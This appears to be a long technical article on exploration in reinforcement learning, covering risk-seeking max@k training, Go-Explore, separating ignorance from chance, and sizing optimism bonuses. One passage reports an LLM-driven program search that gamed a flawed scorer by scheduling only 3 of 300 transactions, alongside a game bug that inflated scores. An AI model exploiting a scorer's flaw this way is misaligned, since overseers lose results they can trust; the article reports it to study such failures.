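The best choice therefore depends on what the agent already has. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) shows this with two attempts and two actions. The safe action returns ½ but fails with a small probability γ, and the risky one returns 1 a quarter of the time. If γ is 0.1, planning one attempt of each kind gives an expected best return of 0.588. An agent that starts with the safe action, and takes the risky one only if the first attempt succeeded, gets 0.608. In some environments with many attempts,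 the gain from adapting this way is about 24%. The agent needs to remember only its best return so far and the reward it has collected in the current attempt.

Poiani and colleagues also proved that learning the best policy for k attempts can take k times as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning, because small probabilities matter more. A half-point difference in success rate hardly matters in a single attempt, but over 100 attempts, an action that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while one that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 39% chance.

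### Training for the top of the distribution

An early example comes from symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that fits a set of data. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time, with a higher reward for a closer fit. Standard training raises the average reward of everything the network writes. They called this the "expectation problem", since the user wants only the best formula. Their alternative maximises

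$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \ge R_\varepsilon\right],$$

where R_ε is the reward that only the top fraction ε of formulas reach. In each batch, the algorithm ignores everything below that threshold and makes the formulas above it more probable, in proportion to how far they exceed it.

On 12 standard problems, with 100 runs of each, this risk-seeking version recovered the exact formula 83.6% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the same network with standard training. For the sum of the first six powers of x, the rates were 100% and 1%. In the search for √x, Petersen and colleagues found that standard training ended with a higher average reward, but its best formula was worse.

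Chance partly determines which formula the network writes next, but a formula that fits the data today will fit the same data equally well tomorrow, so a lucky find is an improvement the agent can reproduce. Writing a formula is like taking the gamble, and using it again is like repeating the untested action after a 10. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, proved that risk-seeking and risk-neutral versions of control as inference have the same optimal policy when the environment is deterministic. In such an environment, risk-seeking can change how an agent searches without making it rely on favorable chance outcomes in the environment.

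Language models made the question more pressing, because users often sample many answers to a hard coding or mathematics problem and keep the best. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives a way to train directly for max@k by transforming the reward of each sampled answer. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes the credit for an answer as its expected improvement over the best of the others. Suppose five answers score 2, 5, 5, 6 and 9. The 9 gets a credit of 3 and the others get none. Ordinary training compares each answer with the average of 5.4, so it would also encourage the 6. The 2026 paper warns that credit that is never negative can still push the model towards inferior answers, so the choice of baseline matters.

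### Training on one problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further with TTT-Discover, a method that trains a language model on a single problem, then keeps the best solution and discards the model. The model, gpt-oss-120b, makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and a program scores every attempt. A run costs about $500.

Two parts of the method favour exceptional results. The training objective uses the exponential weighting that makes control as inference risk-seeking, and adjusts its strength during training. Most attempts also start from an earlier solution. The algorithm ranks these starting points by the best result they have led to, not the average, and adds a bonus for those it has rarely used, much as UCB1 does for rarely tried arms.

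One test was a competition to write the fastest code for a calculation used in protein-structure prediction. On an H100 graphics card, the winning human program took 1,371 microseconds and TTT-Discover's took 1,161. The best of 25,600 attempts by the untrained model took 5,390. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time and timed the results with their own equipment.

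| Training objective | Attempts start from | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adjusted strength | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Exponential, fixed strength | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Expected reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adjusted strength | Nothing | 5,274 |
| Expected reward | Nothing | 5,329 |
| No training | Nothing | 5,352 |

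Training for the expected reward was barely better than no training, while the risk-seeking objective cut the time by more than 40%. But the risk-seeking objective helped only when the model could build on earlier solutions, and building on them accounts for most of the improvement by itself. Each row appears to come from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The method also improved the best known bound on a combinatorics problem that Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Plain sampling did surprisingly well, reaching 0.380906. On another inequality, the method fell just short of the existing record.

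Pursuing the best result doesn't remove the need to explore. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* that TTT-Discover soon produces variations on one kind of algorithm. They trained five slightly different versions of a smaller model together and gave a bonus to attempts on which the five disagreed most, treating disagreement as a sign of ignorance. The solutions stayed more varied, and the best reward rose on three of four tasks.

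### Turning a lucky find into a skill

A program or a formula is easy to keep. A good run through a video game is harder, because the agent has to play it again, perhaps under slightly different conditions. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, deal with this in two stages. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, first looks for a high-scoring path in a simulator that it can reset at will:

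1. Choose a saved state from an archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Restore the simulator to exactly that state.
3. Take random actions for up to 100 steps.
4. Save every new kind of state, along with the actions that led to it. If the archive already has a similar state, keep whichever path scored higher or was shorter.

If an agent can save its state, a lucky move has to happen only once. In the earlier example, random play reaches the reward behind 20 correct moves about once in a million attempts. If the agent can save the state after each correct move and always resumes from the furthest one, it needs about two tries per move, or about 40 in all.

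The result is a fixed list of actions, which can fail as soon as anything in the game changes. In the second stage, a neural network learns from these paths in a simulator with sticky actions, the random action repeats that Machado and colleagues proposed. The network has to learn to recover from these repeats, so it can't just memorise the list.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran both stages on 11 Atari games that had been hard for earlier agents, and the final policies beat the average human score in all of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the paths from the first stage scored 24,758 on average and the trained policies 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier agent. The policies could outscore the paths because they learned from ten paths at once and refined the details. But the policies scored lower than the paths in Gravitar (7,588 compared with 13,385) and Venture (2,281 compared with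 3,074). Some of the paths were evidently hard to repeat under noise, although imperfect training could also explain the lower scores.

Go-Explore had a clearer success with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, with no reward until it had finished. A standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful movements for all four shelves, and the trained policies worked in 99% of trials.

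The second stage also tests whether a path's reward depended on luck. Suppose the simulator stores the coin flip as part of its state. The first stage could then save a path in which the gamble yields 10, and replaying that path would always yield 10. The second stage flips the coin afresh, so the gamble averages 0 again, however long the agent trains. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that some lucky sequences can't be repeated even with the best possible actions, though this was not a major obstacle in their experiments.

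Another version never resets the simulator to a saved state. It learns a policy for returning to earlier states and explores with the noise already present, so it can detect unrepeatable paths early. With some built-in knowledge of the game, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The two-stage version, with similar knowledge, averaged 1,731,645, so a resettable simulator is a considerable advantage when one is available.

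### When the score itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the scores are right. If they contain random errors, searching for the highest score also selects for lucky errors, which is the optimizer's curse again. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) gives the example of a robot controller that walks only 1% of the time. An algorithm that tests each controller once will keep this one if it happens to walk in that test. With 300 controllers like this one, there is a 95% chance that at least one passes.

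*EvoRank* shows that apparent improvements can be almost entirely noise. Patel and Patel (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite part of a system that ranks hotels for online shoppers, and kept the versions that scored best on a small set of searches. Scores on that set rose steadily, but on about 60,000 new searches the best version beat the original by only 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most single changes had a true effect below 0.005, while the small test had a margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009. When they let the model rewrite the whole system, larger improvements became possible, and about 70% of the gain carried over to new searches. They recommend first checking that one hand-made improvement clearly exceeds the noise.

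The usual reply to this objection is to test the winners again on fresh data. Ecoffet and colleagues chose their best policies using 100 episodes each, then reported scores from 1,000 new ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues selected programs on their own tests and submitted them to a contest with hidden tests, where one narrowly beat the best human entry, by 567,062 to 566,997. Re-testing gave weaker results in a second competition, which was judged on speed. A different program was fastest on each of three machines, and none reliably beat the best human one.

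Re-testing can make a score less biased without necessarily improving the search. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it scores better. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the measured gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a change on half of the 16 or 64 questions and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, this method's final result was 1.6 points lower than that of keeping whatever scored better, a difference that could be chance.

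It may be better to accept a promising result provisionally and keep testing it than to demand strong evidence first, which can hold back exploration. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) reaches this conclusion for algorithms that maintain an archive of varied solutions, even though re-testing a standard algorithm's archive exposed many lucky ones. UCB1 treats arms it has rarely tried in a similar way.

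None of this helps if the scorer has a flaw, because a program that exploits the flaw will get the same high score every time. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that inflated scores, and the researchers had to remove the paths that triggered it. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues ran 40 separate searches for a program that schedules database transactions quickly. The winner scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scorer checked that the schedule was valid but not that it was complete. Only two of the 40 searches found this trick, so a single search would probably have missed it, but picking the best of all 40 was certain to select it.

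## Can an agent tell ignorance from chance?

H-UCRL and SOMBRL work as intended only if σ measures the agent's ignorance and leaves out chance. These two kinds of uncertainty are easy to define but hard to estimate separately. Some methods count chance as ignorance, and others fail to detect ignorance.

### Splitting the variance

The definition comes from a standard identity, the law of total variance. Let R be the next reward from an action, and let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment that determine the odds. Then

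$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{ignorance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{chance}}.$$

The ignorance term measures how much the average reward differs between the environments the agent considers possible. The chance term measures the spread in reward that would remain if the agent knew which environment it was in.

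For the untested action, θ is either "always 10" or "always -10", so the average reward is 10 or -10 and the ignorance term is 100. The chance term is zero because the reward doesn't vary under either possibility. For the gamble, the agent already knows the odds, so the whole variance of 100 is chance. A gamble with unknown odds has both ignorance and chance. For that case, the table assumes that every probability of winning is equally likely at first, and that the agent then wins five of ten tries.

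| Action | Ignorance before any try | Chance before any try | Ignorance after ten tries | Chance after ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble, known odds | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gamble, unknown odds | 33 | 67 | 8 | 92 |
| Untested action | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the first try, an agent whose model predicts only the next reward can't tell either gamble from the untested action. The three differ in how the prediction would change with more data, so the agent has to estimate that too.

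### Estimating the two parts

Most deep agents use an ensemble. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, in which each network predicts a mean and a spread. The average of the predicted spreads estimates chance, and the variance of the predicted means estimates ignorance. Suppose five networks predict means of 10, 10, -10, 10 and -10 for the untested action, each with almost no spread. The variance of those means is 96, so nearly all the estimated uncertainty is ignorance. For a familiar gamble, all five should predict a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the variance of the means is 0 and the estimated uncertainty is all chance.

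However, the networks have no data on the untested action, so they disagree about it only because they started from different random weights. They could just as easily all predict 0. Charpentier and colleagues point out that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to flag unfamiliar states, and they found no proof or experiment showing that its disagreement shrinks as data accumulate. Dropout, a substitute that requires less computation, uses one network and switches off random parts of it for each prediction. Its uncertainty estimate provably doesn't shrink with data, so an agent could keep giving a bonus to an action it has tried thousands of times.

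Bayesian models such as Gaussian processes have a rule for how fast ignorance shrinks, but the rule depends on how much noise they assume. If a model assumes that rewards vary by 1 around their average when they really vary by 10, then after 25 tries the margin on its estimate of the average will be about 0.2 when it should be about 2.

Over many steps, the agent needs the variance of the expected return across plausible models, not the variance of the return itself. A branch of the field called distributional reinforcement learning estimates the spread of returns, and in a well-known environment that spread is entirely chance. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, showed that the variance of the expected return, U, can be calculated backwards from later states to earlier ones:

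$$U(s) = \gamma^2\left(u(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[U(s')\right]\right).$$

Here u(s) is the total variance in the value of the next state minus the part due to chance. The best earlier method subtracted too little for chance, so in a small example it put the variance at 21.3 instead of the exact 15.7. The exact formula requires that the agent never visits a state twice in an episode and that data about one state reveal nothing about another. Neural networks break the second condition because they generalise between states, so Luis and colleagues could only approximate U in their larger experiments. The approximation still let optimistic agents learn from less data.

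### The noisy television

A well-known thought experiment shows what happens when an agent doesn't distinguish ignorance from chance. The agent receives a bonus for surprise, measured by the error in its predictions. While exploring a building, it finds a television showing random static. Its predictions improve and the bonus fades everywhere except at the television. Experience can't make the static predictable, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus there and stays in front of the screen.

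The three actions show the same effect. Suppose the bonus is 0.6 times the size of the prediction error. The best prediction for the gamble is 0, which is always off by 10, so the gamble scores 0 + 6 = 6 on every try. The best prediction for the safe action is 5, which is always off by 1, so the safe action scores 5 + 0.6 = 5.6. If the untested action turns out badly, the agent will therefore take the gamble forever.

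This agent can know the odds perfectly and still prefer the gamble because its result is hard to predict. It doesn't expect to win, unlike an agent under control as inference. It can receive the bonus even when there is no chance of reward, as in the television example.

An exploration bonus based on disagreement between networks should eventually stop rewarding noise. If each network predicts the average picture, they all end up predicting the same grey blur, and the bonus disappears. This happens slowly because estimating the average of something noisy takes many samples, so even an agent that measures its ignorance correctly will find more of it in noisy places.

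### Ordinary optimism in noisy tasks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OVD-Explorer*, tested whether this matters in practice, with agents that have no world model. Earlier methods had combined optimism with an estimate of noise, but only for agents choosing from a short list of actions. OVD-Explorer extended the idea to continuous movements. It uses two networks that each predict a whole distribution of returns, treating the difference between them as ignorance (σₑ) and the spread within them as chance (σₐ). With normal distributions, its exploration score for an action rises with

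$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\beta\,\sigma_e}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β sets the degree of optimism. What counts is therefore the ratio of ignorance to chance. With β = 1 and σₑ = 2, the expression is 0.98 if σₐ is 2 and 0.66 if σₐ is 10. It is 0.5 for a gamble with known odds and close to 1 for the untested action.

In GridChaos, a navigation task, the agent gets 100 points for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. Random disturbances push it harder in some areas than in others. Over five runs, OVD-Explorer averaged 59.3. DOAC, an optimistic agent that ignores noise, averaged 3.0, and DSAC, which has no optimism bonus, never reached the goal. Liu and colleagues suggest that DOAC went to the noisy area because its estimate of ignorance was higher there, and then got stuck.

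With very weak noise, the two optimistic agents, OVD-Explorer and DOAC, did equally well. In four versions of the task with more noise near the goal, OVD-Explorer succeeded in about six of 20 runs and DOAC in about four. A variant of OVD-Explorer that was less pessimistic about current returns succeeded in about seven.

On simulated robots with added noise, DOAC did worse than DSAC on four of five tasks. It also did worse on four of the five standard tasks, where the environment is deterministic, so optimism being drawn to noise in the environment can't be the whole explanation. The averages over the noisy tasks (423 for OVD-Explorer, 408 for DSAC and 270 for DOAC) exaggerate how much worse DOAC did, because a single pendulum task accounts for most of its deficit.

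### Ignorance that is not worth reducing

Even a perfect estimate of ignorance doesn't determine how much the agent should explore. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) studies bandits whose average rewards drift over time and whose individual payoffs are noisy. Both make the agent less certain about an arm, but they should have opposite effects on exploration.

Suppose the agent's uncertainty about an arm's current average has variance P, and each payoff has noise of variance s. One try reduces the agent's variance by

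$$\frac{P^2}{P+s}.$$

Suppose P is the variance of the agent's estimate of an arm's mean reward, and s is the variance of the noise in each reward. If P is 4 for two arms, trying an arm once reduces P by 3.2 when s is 1, but by only 0.15 when s is 100. The agent is equally ignorant about both arms, but it learns almost nothing from trying the noisy one once. UCB gives both arms the same bonus despite this difference.

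Piray proved that the ideal bonus never rises with noise and never falls with drift. The proof defines the bonus by letting the agent choose between pulling one arm and retiring permanently on a fixed salary. The bonus is how much the salary must exceed the arm's estimated reward for the two options to be equally good. Noise can't make an arm more valuable to explore, because an agent with clean observations could always add noise to them and act as an agent with noisy observations would. Drift can, because what the agent has learned about an arm gradually goes out of date, so there is always more to learn.

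In simulations with four arms, an agent that ignored this distinction could do worse than one that never explored and always chose the arm with the highest estimate. When the arms differed mainly in noise, UCB had a regret of 100 and posterior sampling 105, compared with 85 for never exploring and 74 for Piray's own rule, CAUSE. When the arms differed mainly in drift, never exploring was worst, with a regret of 323, compared with 139 for UCB and 103 for CAUSE. All these agents knew the exact amounts of drift and noise and calculated their uncertainty correctly, so the failures came from the size of the bonus, not from confusing ignorance with chance.

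A real agent has to infer the drift and the noise from its data. It can tell them apart because drift makes payoffs close together in time resemble each other, while independent noise does not. In another simulation, an agent that couldn't adjust its estimate of the noise mistook noise for drift and explored the noisy arms 2.6 times as often as an agent that inferred both.

CAUSE comes from control as inference, the theory that leads planners to overvalue the gamble. But CAUSE converts rewards into chances of success with an S-shaped curve that levels off, instead of an exponential. With the exponential, CAUSE couldn't distinguish drift from noise and did worse than never exploring.

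### Confidence about the unfamiliar

The errors so far make agents explore too much. Agents also commonly explore too little, especially when all the networks in an ensemble share a limitation. Suppose an action pays 10 in even-numbered rounds and -10 in odd-numbered ones, but the agent's model doesn't record the round number. Its data look exactly like those of a fair gamble. Every network predicts even odds, so the networks agree and the ensemble attributes all the variance to chance. An agent that tracked the round number could take this action in even rounds and the safe action in odd ones, and average 7.5 instead of the 5 it gets by always taking the safe action.

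*Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (2025) argues that this is a general problem. When a model is too simple or constrained to fit the truth, common methods count part of its error as randomness in the data, so they overstate chance and understate ignorance. An optimistic agent would then get no bonus for investigating something it could learn.

World models that compress images have a related weakness. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-style models on four simulated movement tasks, along with ensembles of five networks to measure disagreement. They generated imagined 50-step trajectories from familiar and unfamiliar states, then ran the same actions in the simulator to see the actual outcomes.

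Disagreement was higher at first in the unfamiliar states, as it should be. It then fell quickly to the level seen in familiar states, even though the imagined body positions moved further and further from the real ones. The imagined trajectories also consistently predicted too much reward. Berger and colleagues think that the model pulls its predictions back towards situations it knows well, which in these tasks tend to be situations where a trained agent earns high rewards. (They base this explanation partly on two-dimensional plots of a few trajectories and describe that part as an observation, not a firm finding.)

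SOMBRL's bonus adds up disagreement along an imagined trajectory. With a model like this, the agent would get a bonus for the first few unfamiliar steps and little for the rest, however wrong the model's predictions were. The agent would also be unintentionally optimistic, because the model predicts too much reward in trajectories that look well understood.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu et al., 2026) found that some measures of ignorance are lower in places the model has never seen. The researchers trained world models in a maze, then opened a door to a new room. They scored each measure by how often it was higher for a random image from the new room than for one from the old maze, so guessing would score 0.5. For DreamerV3, all ten existing measures they tested scored below 0.5, and an ensemble of complete models scored 0.21. The new room had familiar-looking walls, so the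 models made confident predictions about it.

Another test fed random actions into imagined trajectories. The usual measures barely changed for DreamerV3 but did better with OC-STORM, a transformer model, where disagreement within one kind of ensemble rose fourfold on a walking task. How well a method detects ignorance therefore depends partly on the world model.

### Counting the evidence

The remedy that Wen and colleagues propose, the Lucid World Model (LucidWM), makes the network output an amount of evidence S along with its prediction. The model's "doubt" is then

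$$u = \frac{2}{2+S}.$$

Doubt is 1 with no evidence and 0.01 with 198 observations. By this measure, DreamerV3 treats every transition, even one it has never seen, as if 198 observations supported it. LucidWM adds a penalty on evidence, so evidence stays high only where the training data support it. LucidWM scored between 0.77 and 0.96 on the new-room test with four different world models. Its doubt rose on every task when the imagined actions became random.

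This is good evidence that LucidWM detects unfamiliar situations, but it may not ignore chance. In a simple table of states and actions, S would be the number of tries, and the doubt about a fair gamble would drop to 0.002 after 1,000 of them. But training doesn't count tries. It finds the smallest amount of evidence that can support the prediction. A prediction of even odds needs no evidence, because the model assumes even odds before it has any data. According to Wen and colleagues' own proof, the doubt about an outcome with equally likely results therefore stays at 1 however much data the model has.

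Doubt can make an agent cautious. In one demonstration, an agent that turned back when its doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. If a designer used the same measure of doubt as an exploration bonus, the gamble would keep the maximum bonus forever, and the agent would have the television problem again.

### Disagreement among samples from one model

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses the variation among predicted futures as an exploration bonus. Its world model can generate different futures for the same actions. The planner samples ten of them, measures how much they vary, and scores plans higher if they lead towards the goal and have varied futures. Feng and colleagues call the samples an ensemble, but all ten come from one trained model.

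The paper proves that the variation between samples is the total variance that the model predicts. For a gamble that the model has learned perfectly, half the samples win and half lose, so the variance is 100 however often the agent has tried it. For the untested action, a single model might predict one result with certainty, making the variance zero. The bonus could therefore favour the gamble and add nothing to the untested action.

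The paper links its bonus to information gain, the amount that the agent expects to learn from acting, by treating the random numbers that generate each sample as if they were hidden facts about the world. This works when the model's randomness represents something fixed that the agent can find out. In one test, a robot has to find the fridge in a kitchen it hasn't seen before. The model has learned that fridges can be in many places, so its samples differ in what they show behind the robot. The fridge's position is random across the kitchens in the training data but fixed in this one, so the robot is ignorant of something it can learn by turning round. A television in the same kitchen would also make the samples vary, but the robot would learn nothing useful by watching it.

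In the six trials where most of the fridge was hidden at the start, the robot succeeded five times with the bonus and once without it. In the 22 trials where the fridge was fully visible, it succeeded 19 times with the bonus and 21 times without. This is the expected pattern, though the samples are small. The tests had no source of pure noise, so they don't show whether the bonus would attract the robot to one.

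### Bad luck in written lessons

Agents built on language models often learn by writing notes after a task and reading them before the next one. These notes can present one chance result as a general rule. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often such notes change a later decision, using 11 language models and 90,084 answers.

Each of 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, offered two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, the better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The experimenter decided which tool the previous run had used and whether it had worked, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then received the log, the latest result and one note, and named the tool it would try first.

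After a chance failure of the better tool, models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they read the lesson from that failure, and in 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note. They had little reason to switch. The log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 209 of 240 runs, and one more failure would lower its success rate only from 87.1% to 86.7%.

Some of the switching may have been reasonable. Without a statement in the log that failures were independent, a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken. Piray's agents face the same ambiguity between noise and drift. With that statement, the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 without it. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading a lesson from the better tool's run, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39% of cases after a failure.

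The experiment tests learning from bad luck in written lessons, not optimistic planning. The models abandoned a good tool too quickly, which is the opposite of an optimistic planner's tendency to stick with a bad gamble. Lucky successes had almost no effect. After one, models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant note.

Nakayashiki also changed the instructions for writing lessons. Asking the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the writer to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. ESPER makes a similar correction to stored runs by labeling each with its group's average return instead of its own.

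## How the size of the bonus changes what the agent does

Even an agent that measures its ignorance perfectly needs a rule for turning that measurement into a bonus. If the bonus is too small, the agent never tries some actions worth trying, and if it is too large or shrinks too slowly, the agent keeps choosing actions it has good reason to drop.

### Three actions and a range of bonuses

Suppose the bonus is k standard deviations of an action's return and never shrinks. The gamble averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10, so it scores 10k. The safe action averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 5 + k. If k is above 5/9, the gamble scores higher, and the agent keeps choosing it because no result changes either score. The untested action also starts with a score of 10k, so the agent never tries it if k is below 5/9. As with λ in control as inference, no fixed k makes the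 agent try the untested action and avoid the gamble.

Suppose the bonus shrinks as the agent learns. After n tries of the gamble, with equal wins and losses, the bonus is 10k/√n. If we ignore the safe action's much smaller bonus, the agent drops the gamble when 10k/√n falls to 5, which takes about 4k² tries. With k = 2, this takes 16 tries and 80 points are lost. With k = 4, it takes 64 tries and 320 points are lost, so doubling the bonus quadruples the loss.

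The agent can also lose points when the bonus is too small, because it never tries the untested action. If k is below ½, that action's score of 10k stays below 5, and the agent loses 5 points in every round if the action is good. The table totals both kinds of loss over 100 rounds, for an untested action that is equally likely to be good or bad.

| k | Untested action | Tries of the gamble if the untested action is bad | Tries of the gamble if it is good | Average regret |
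|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never tried | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| 1 | Tried once | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| 2 | Tried once | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| 4 | Tried once | 64 | 16 | 248 |

(The agent drops the gamble sooner when the untested action is good, because the gamble then has to compete with 10 instead of 5.)

With k = 4, the agent loses as much as one that never explores. Over 1,000 rounds, however, it still loses about 248, while the agent that never explores loses 2,500.

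The best k here is just above ½, but only because the untested action has an even chance of being good. If the agent puts that chance at 10%, the action's average is -8 and its standard deviation is 6, so k has to exceed about 2.2 before the agent tries it. An agent with that k also loses about 90 points on the gamble. The trial gains an average of 36.5 points over 100 rounds and 486.5 over 1,000, so the larger bonus makes up for that loss only in the longer run. A designer who doesn't know how unpromising the good actions will look, or how long the agent will run, can't work out the right k in advance.

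### Small average losses and rare large ones

In bandit theory, a carefully chosen bonus keeps an agent's average regret as low as Lai and Robbins' limit allows. But Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that when an agent reaches this limit, the chance that its regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x for most continuous reward distributions. Over T rounds, the agent therefore has roughly a 1 in T chance of losing an amount proportional to T, as if it had hardly learned anything. This applies to posterior sampling as well as to UCB.

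Very large regret usually occurs when the best arm does badly in its first few tries while the inferior arms perform as they normally do. The agent then neglects the best arm for a very long time. Optimism is meant to prevent this, but a bonus reduced to minimise average regret is only just large enough to do so.

A larger bonus makes large losses less likely but raises average regret. Fan and Glynn modified UCB to explore 1 + b times as much, which for normally distributed rewards means multiplying the bonus by √(1+b). The chance of a loss above x then falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b) as x grows, and average regret rises by a factor of 1 + b. Large losses become more likely when the bonus is set too low or the agent underestimates the noise in the rewards.

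| Bonus, relative to the size with the lowest average regret | Average regret over T rounds | Chance of a loss above x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | Grows at least as fast as about T^(3/4) | Falls no faster than about 1/x^(1/4) |
| The same | Proportional to log T | Falls as about 1/x |
| 1.41 times | Proportional to log T, but twice as large | Falls as about 1/x² |

Making the bonus too small increases regret much more than making it too large. A bonus that is 41% too large doubles regret, while halving the bonus changes regret's growth from logarithmic to nearly proportional, about T^(3/4) over T rounds. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, before any constants. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) shows a similar effect when η, the constant that scales UCB's bonus, is very small. Regret then grows at least as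 fast as about T^(1−2η), which is T^0.8 for η = 0.1.

Streaks in the rewards are similarly harmful, because the agent learns less from ten results in one streak than from ten independent ones. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm gives a reward of 1 on 80% of tries and 0 on the rest, and the second-best arm is 5 percentage points worse. With independent tries, the chance of regret above x falls as about x^(−1.16). If a 1 follows another 1 with probability 0.875 but follows a 0 with probability only 0.5, the arm still averages 80%, but the exponent becomes −0.50 and average regret grows at least as fast as about √T.

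An agent can protect itself much better against very large losses by giving up logarithmic regret. The policy in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design* has average regret of order √T, and its chance of a loss proportional to T falls exponentially with √T. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) works out the best possible trade-off for the cases in between. The right trade-off depends on whether the agent will run thousands of times, so that only the average matters, or just once.

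As with SOMBRL, the constants in proofs are a poor guide to the right bonus size for RBMLE. For normally distributed rewards with variance σ² and a gap Δ between the two best arms, the proof by Liu and colleagues requires a weight tα(t) of at least (256σ²/Δ) log t. With two arms, the regret bound at that weight is 256 times Lai and Robbins' lower bound.

### Margins that are far too wide

UCRL2 has the same problem on a larger scale, since it needs a margin of error for every action in every state. Suppose there are 10 states and 2 actions, and the accepted failure risk is 0.05. By step 10,000, the agent has tried an action 1,000 times in one state and reached the same next state every time. UCRL2's formula still lets the planner move up to 69% of the probability to the next state with the highest estimated value.

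Two later versions narrowed these margins. UCRL2B, which Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric analysed in 2020, uses a form of Bernstein's inequality, in which the margin depends on how much the observed results vary. UCRL3, from *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), sets a separate, tighter margin for the probability of each next state. With a standard inequality of this kind, a next state that never appeared in those 1,000 tries could have a probability of at most about 4%. *Tightening Exploration* reports that earlier variants took so long to start learning that they were impractical for even a moderate number of states. UCRL3 did significantly better and kept their guarantees.

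*Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect of wide margins in RiverSwim, a standard test with only six states. UCRL2 performed poorly because it predicted values well above the real ones and took much longer to correct them than the paper's own optimistic method.

### Many small bonuses add up

Even if each bonus is the right size on its own, the bonuses can be too large in combination. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) explain this with an environment that sends the agent at random to one of many states, each with its own reward.

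Suppose there are 100 such states, equally likely, and each pays an unknown average reward with noise of standard deviation 1. After 1,000 episodes the agent has seen each state about ten times, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.32. An optimistic agent that raises all 100 estimates by that amount overrates the episode by 0.32. But some estimates are too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel, and the standard error for the whole episode is only 0.03. The combined bonus is therefore ten times too large, or √S times too large with S states.

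Giving each estimate its own range makes a box of possible combinations, but the combinations that the data support form an ellipse inside it. The optimistic agent chooses the corner of the box, where every estimate is at its limit at once. Osband and Van Roy measured the effect with 1,000 episodes of data. As they added states, UCRL2's predicted values rose far above the true ones, even when it was given the exact transition probabilities. The values from posterior sampling stayed close to the true ones.

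The same thing happens over time. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, compare two actions. One gives a single reward with variance σ². The other leads along a chain of H steps, each with an independent reward of variance σ²/H. After n tries of each, the agent is equally uncertain about both totals, with a standard error of σ/√n. An agent that adds a bonus at every step gives the chain

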